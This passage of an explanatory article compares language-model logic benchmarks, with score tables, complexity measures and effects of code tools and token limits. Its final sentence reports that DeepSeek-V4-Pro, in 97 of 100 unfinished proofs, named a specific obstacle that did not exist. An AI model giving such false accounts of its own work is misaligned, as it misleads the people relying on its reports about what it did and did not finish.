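In QMFOLBench, by Zheng and colleagues, depth 20 means a chain of 20 rules, with at most 20 distractors. In ProloNg, depth 20 is the length of the longest branch in a tree of 1,820 rules, accompanied by 4,855 facts. QMFOLBench's largest problems have about as many rules as ProloNg programs of depth 6 to 8, where the best models also do well. Counting by depth also makes the drops in scores on ProloNg look more sudden than they are. The number of rules doubles between depths 14 and 16, where Claude Opus 4.7 broke down.

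Straight chains can be much longer before models start to fail. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B". Most of the models still scored 95% to 100% at 128 steps, but the correct answer was always True, so a model that always answered True would have scored 100%.

In another part of the same study, the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models that answer without long reasoning mostly kept answering True and scored about 0%. That is far below chance, but it is weak evidence of bad logic, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion and the prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" in such cases. Still, it means their perfect scores on the long chains prove very little. The evidence is better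 for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, which correctly answered all 18 of the 128-step chains it finished. It also answered "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory problems, so its answers did depend on the premises.

Neither straight chains nor ProloNg requires a model to search. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang et al., 2025) measures search by "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to find the next correct step. A straight chain of any length has a lookahead of 1, because there is only one way to go. If Fae belongs to two categories and one of them leads to a dead end two steps later, a model has to look further ahead.

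On an older test of finding paths through networks, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but the problems had an average lookahead below 2. When Rameshkumar and colleagues generated problems with a lookahead of up to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly, and it also dropped on very long straight chains. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may get further. In the proof tests of Arkoudas and Batzoglou, the accuracy of the four best models fell only slowly as proofs got longer, and Gemini 3.1's accuracy hardly changed.

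### Is there a critical point?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, argue that accuracy holds steady up to a certain complexity and then collapses, much as water suddenly freezes. Their measure of complexity adds up the logical symbols in a problem, each with a weight, and the number of reasoning steps h:

complexity = √(sum of the weights of all symbols + 2h)

"And" and "or" each have a weight of 1, "not" and the quantifiers 2, "if … then" and "if and only if" 3, and exclusive "or" 3.5. The story about furry snakes has three quantifiers, two "if … then"s, one "not" and one "and", and takes two steps. Its complexity is √(6 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 4), or about 4.4.

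The researchers sorted problems with three possible answers into nine groups by complexity. These are some of the results, against a chance level of 33.3%:

| Model | Group 1 (simplest) | Group 3 | Group 5 | Group 7 | Group 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 74.9% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0% | 87.4% | 70.1% | 59.1% | 43.5% |
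| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3% | 87.3% | 71.8% | 48.1% | 46.9% |

The comparison with freezing fits Qwen3-14B, which fell from 70.1% in group 6 to 32.0% in group 8, better than it fits GPT-4.1 Mini, which declined more gradually. The two strongest models were still 10 to 14 points above chance in the hardest group, although Zhang and colleagues write that all models end up guessing.

Among problems of similar length (14 to 17 premises), accuracy fell from 78% to 50% as complexity rose, so complexity captures more than length. But the researchers chose the weights in the complexity measure to track accuracy as closely as possible, and its correlation with accuracy (−0.40) is only slightly stronger than that of the number of steps alone (−0.37).

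These collapses also come from models that wrote out little reasoning. The answers the paper analyses are 24 to 415 tokens long, while reasoning models often write thousands. Asking Qwen2.5-7B for a chain of thought raised its accuracy at nearly every level of complexity, but the steep fall began at the same level. The critical points may therefore apply only to short answers, and we can't infer from them where a current reasoning model's accuracy would collapse.

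### HyperLogic-Hard and the use of code

The problems in *HyperLogic* started as short Chinese puzzles written by undergraduates trained in logic, which language models then rewrote to be harder. Two AI agents independently translated each problem into a formal model, solvers computed the answers, and a human expert settled the disagreements.

HyperLogic-Base has 195 items with about five questions each, and an item counts as correct only if all its answers are correct. HyperLogic-Hard has 100 long problems with one question each. These problems have too many possible combinations to work through in writing.

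| Model | Base | Hard, direct answer | Hard, with code | Hard, with code and logic library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |

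"Direct answer" here means a single call without tools, though the models could still reason at length. The scores on Hard are far lower than any on FOLIO, but they are not near chance. The answer can be a number (55,002 for one problem), a list or a whole table, so guessing helps only on the yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 5 therefore scored 15.6% by solving a few very hard problems, whereas a model that scores 50% on ProloNg may have solved none. The strict scoring on Base also makes the models look weaker than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the individual questions right, and most of the items it failed had only one wrong answer.

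Being able to write and run code raised scores on Hard by 17 to 40 points. Most models wrote ordinary Python programs that listed the candidate solutions and tested each one against the rules. Few used a solver unprompted. When also given the logic library that had produced the official answers, five models improved and two got worse.

The problem whose answer is 55,002 shows how using the library could lead to a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it correctly with plain Python. With the library, the model mistakenly made the rule about frozen funds apply only if someone had made an early payment. The solver then correctly counted the solutions to the miswritten rules, which came to 63,092.

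Without code, the models' main trouble was keeping track of cases. A language model that sorted the errors on Base classed 50% to 64% of each model's errors as missing or invalid cases, and only 12% to 26% as misread rules. With code, the program lists the cases, and the model only has to state the rules correctly.

A solver helps less on short problems. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 translate English problems into Prolog and run them. On problems two to five steps deep with an unusual treatment of negation, these models scored 100% and 99%, compared with 95% and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o4-mini reasoning by themselves.

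### A missing procedure, or too much to keep track of?

Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a robust general procedure for working backwards from a query. The differences in accuracy across depths support this, because a solver that reliably took one goal at a time would do equally well at every depth. But limits on attention and effort would explain their results at least as well. The models carried out the procedure almost perfectly on small programs, and larger programs need only more of the same steps. The models also lost accuracy at depth 0, where the only task is to find a line.

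Most of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini) also averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is less than four tokens per goal. Just copying out the rules and facts that the proof needs would take roughly 40,000 tokens, so these models can't have written out a full proof. The 64,000-token limit would have left little room for one anyway.

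*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar pattern for puzzles. As the puzzles got harder, reasoning models at first wrote more, but past a certain difficulty they wrote less and failed, with much of their token allowance unused. Rameshkumar and colleagues point out that some of these puzzles need exponentially many steps, so token limits could still explain part of the failure.

More reasoning effort would probably help some models and not others. On the hardest third of HyperLogic-Base, Claude Opus 5 typically used 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. GLM-5.3 wrote slightly more when it was wrong than when it was right, and in 99 of 585 runs it reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a readable answer. The Qwen3.5 models also wrote more as ProloNg programs got deeper, but this did not keep their accuracy from falling.

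SWI-Prolog, a standard Prolog system, answers the largest ProloNg queries in about half a second. The problems are already in code, so a model with access to such a system could run them and would probably score close to 100%.

Neither ProloNg nor HyperLogic has been tested on people. At ten seconds per goal, a person would need more than 15 hours to work through a depth-22 proof by hand, and overlooking a single line would make the result wrong. But a person who stopped after an hour would know that the proof was unfinished, whereas in 97 of 100 cases DeepSeek-V4-Pro named a specific obstacle that did not exist.
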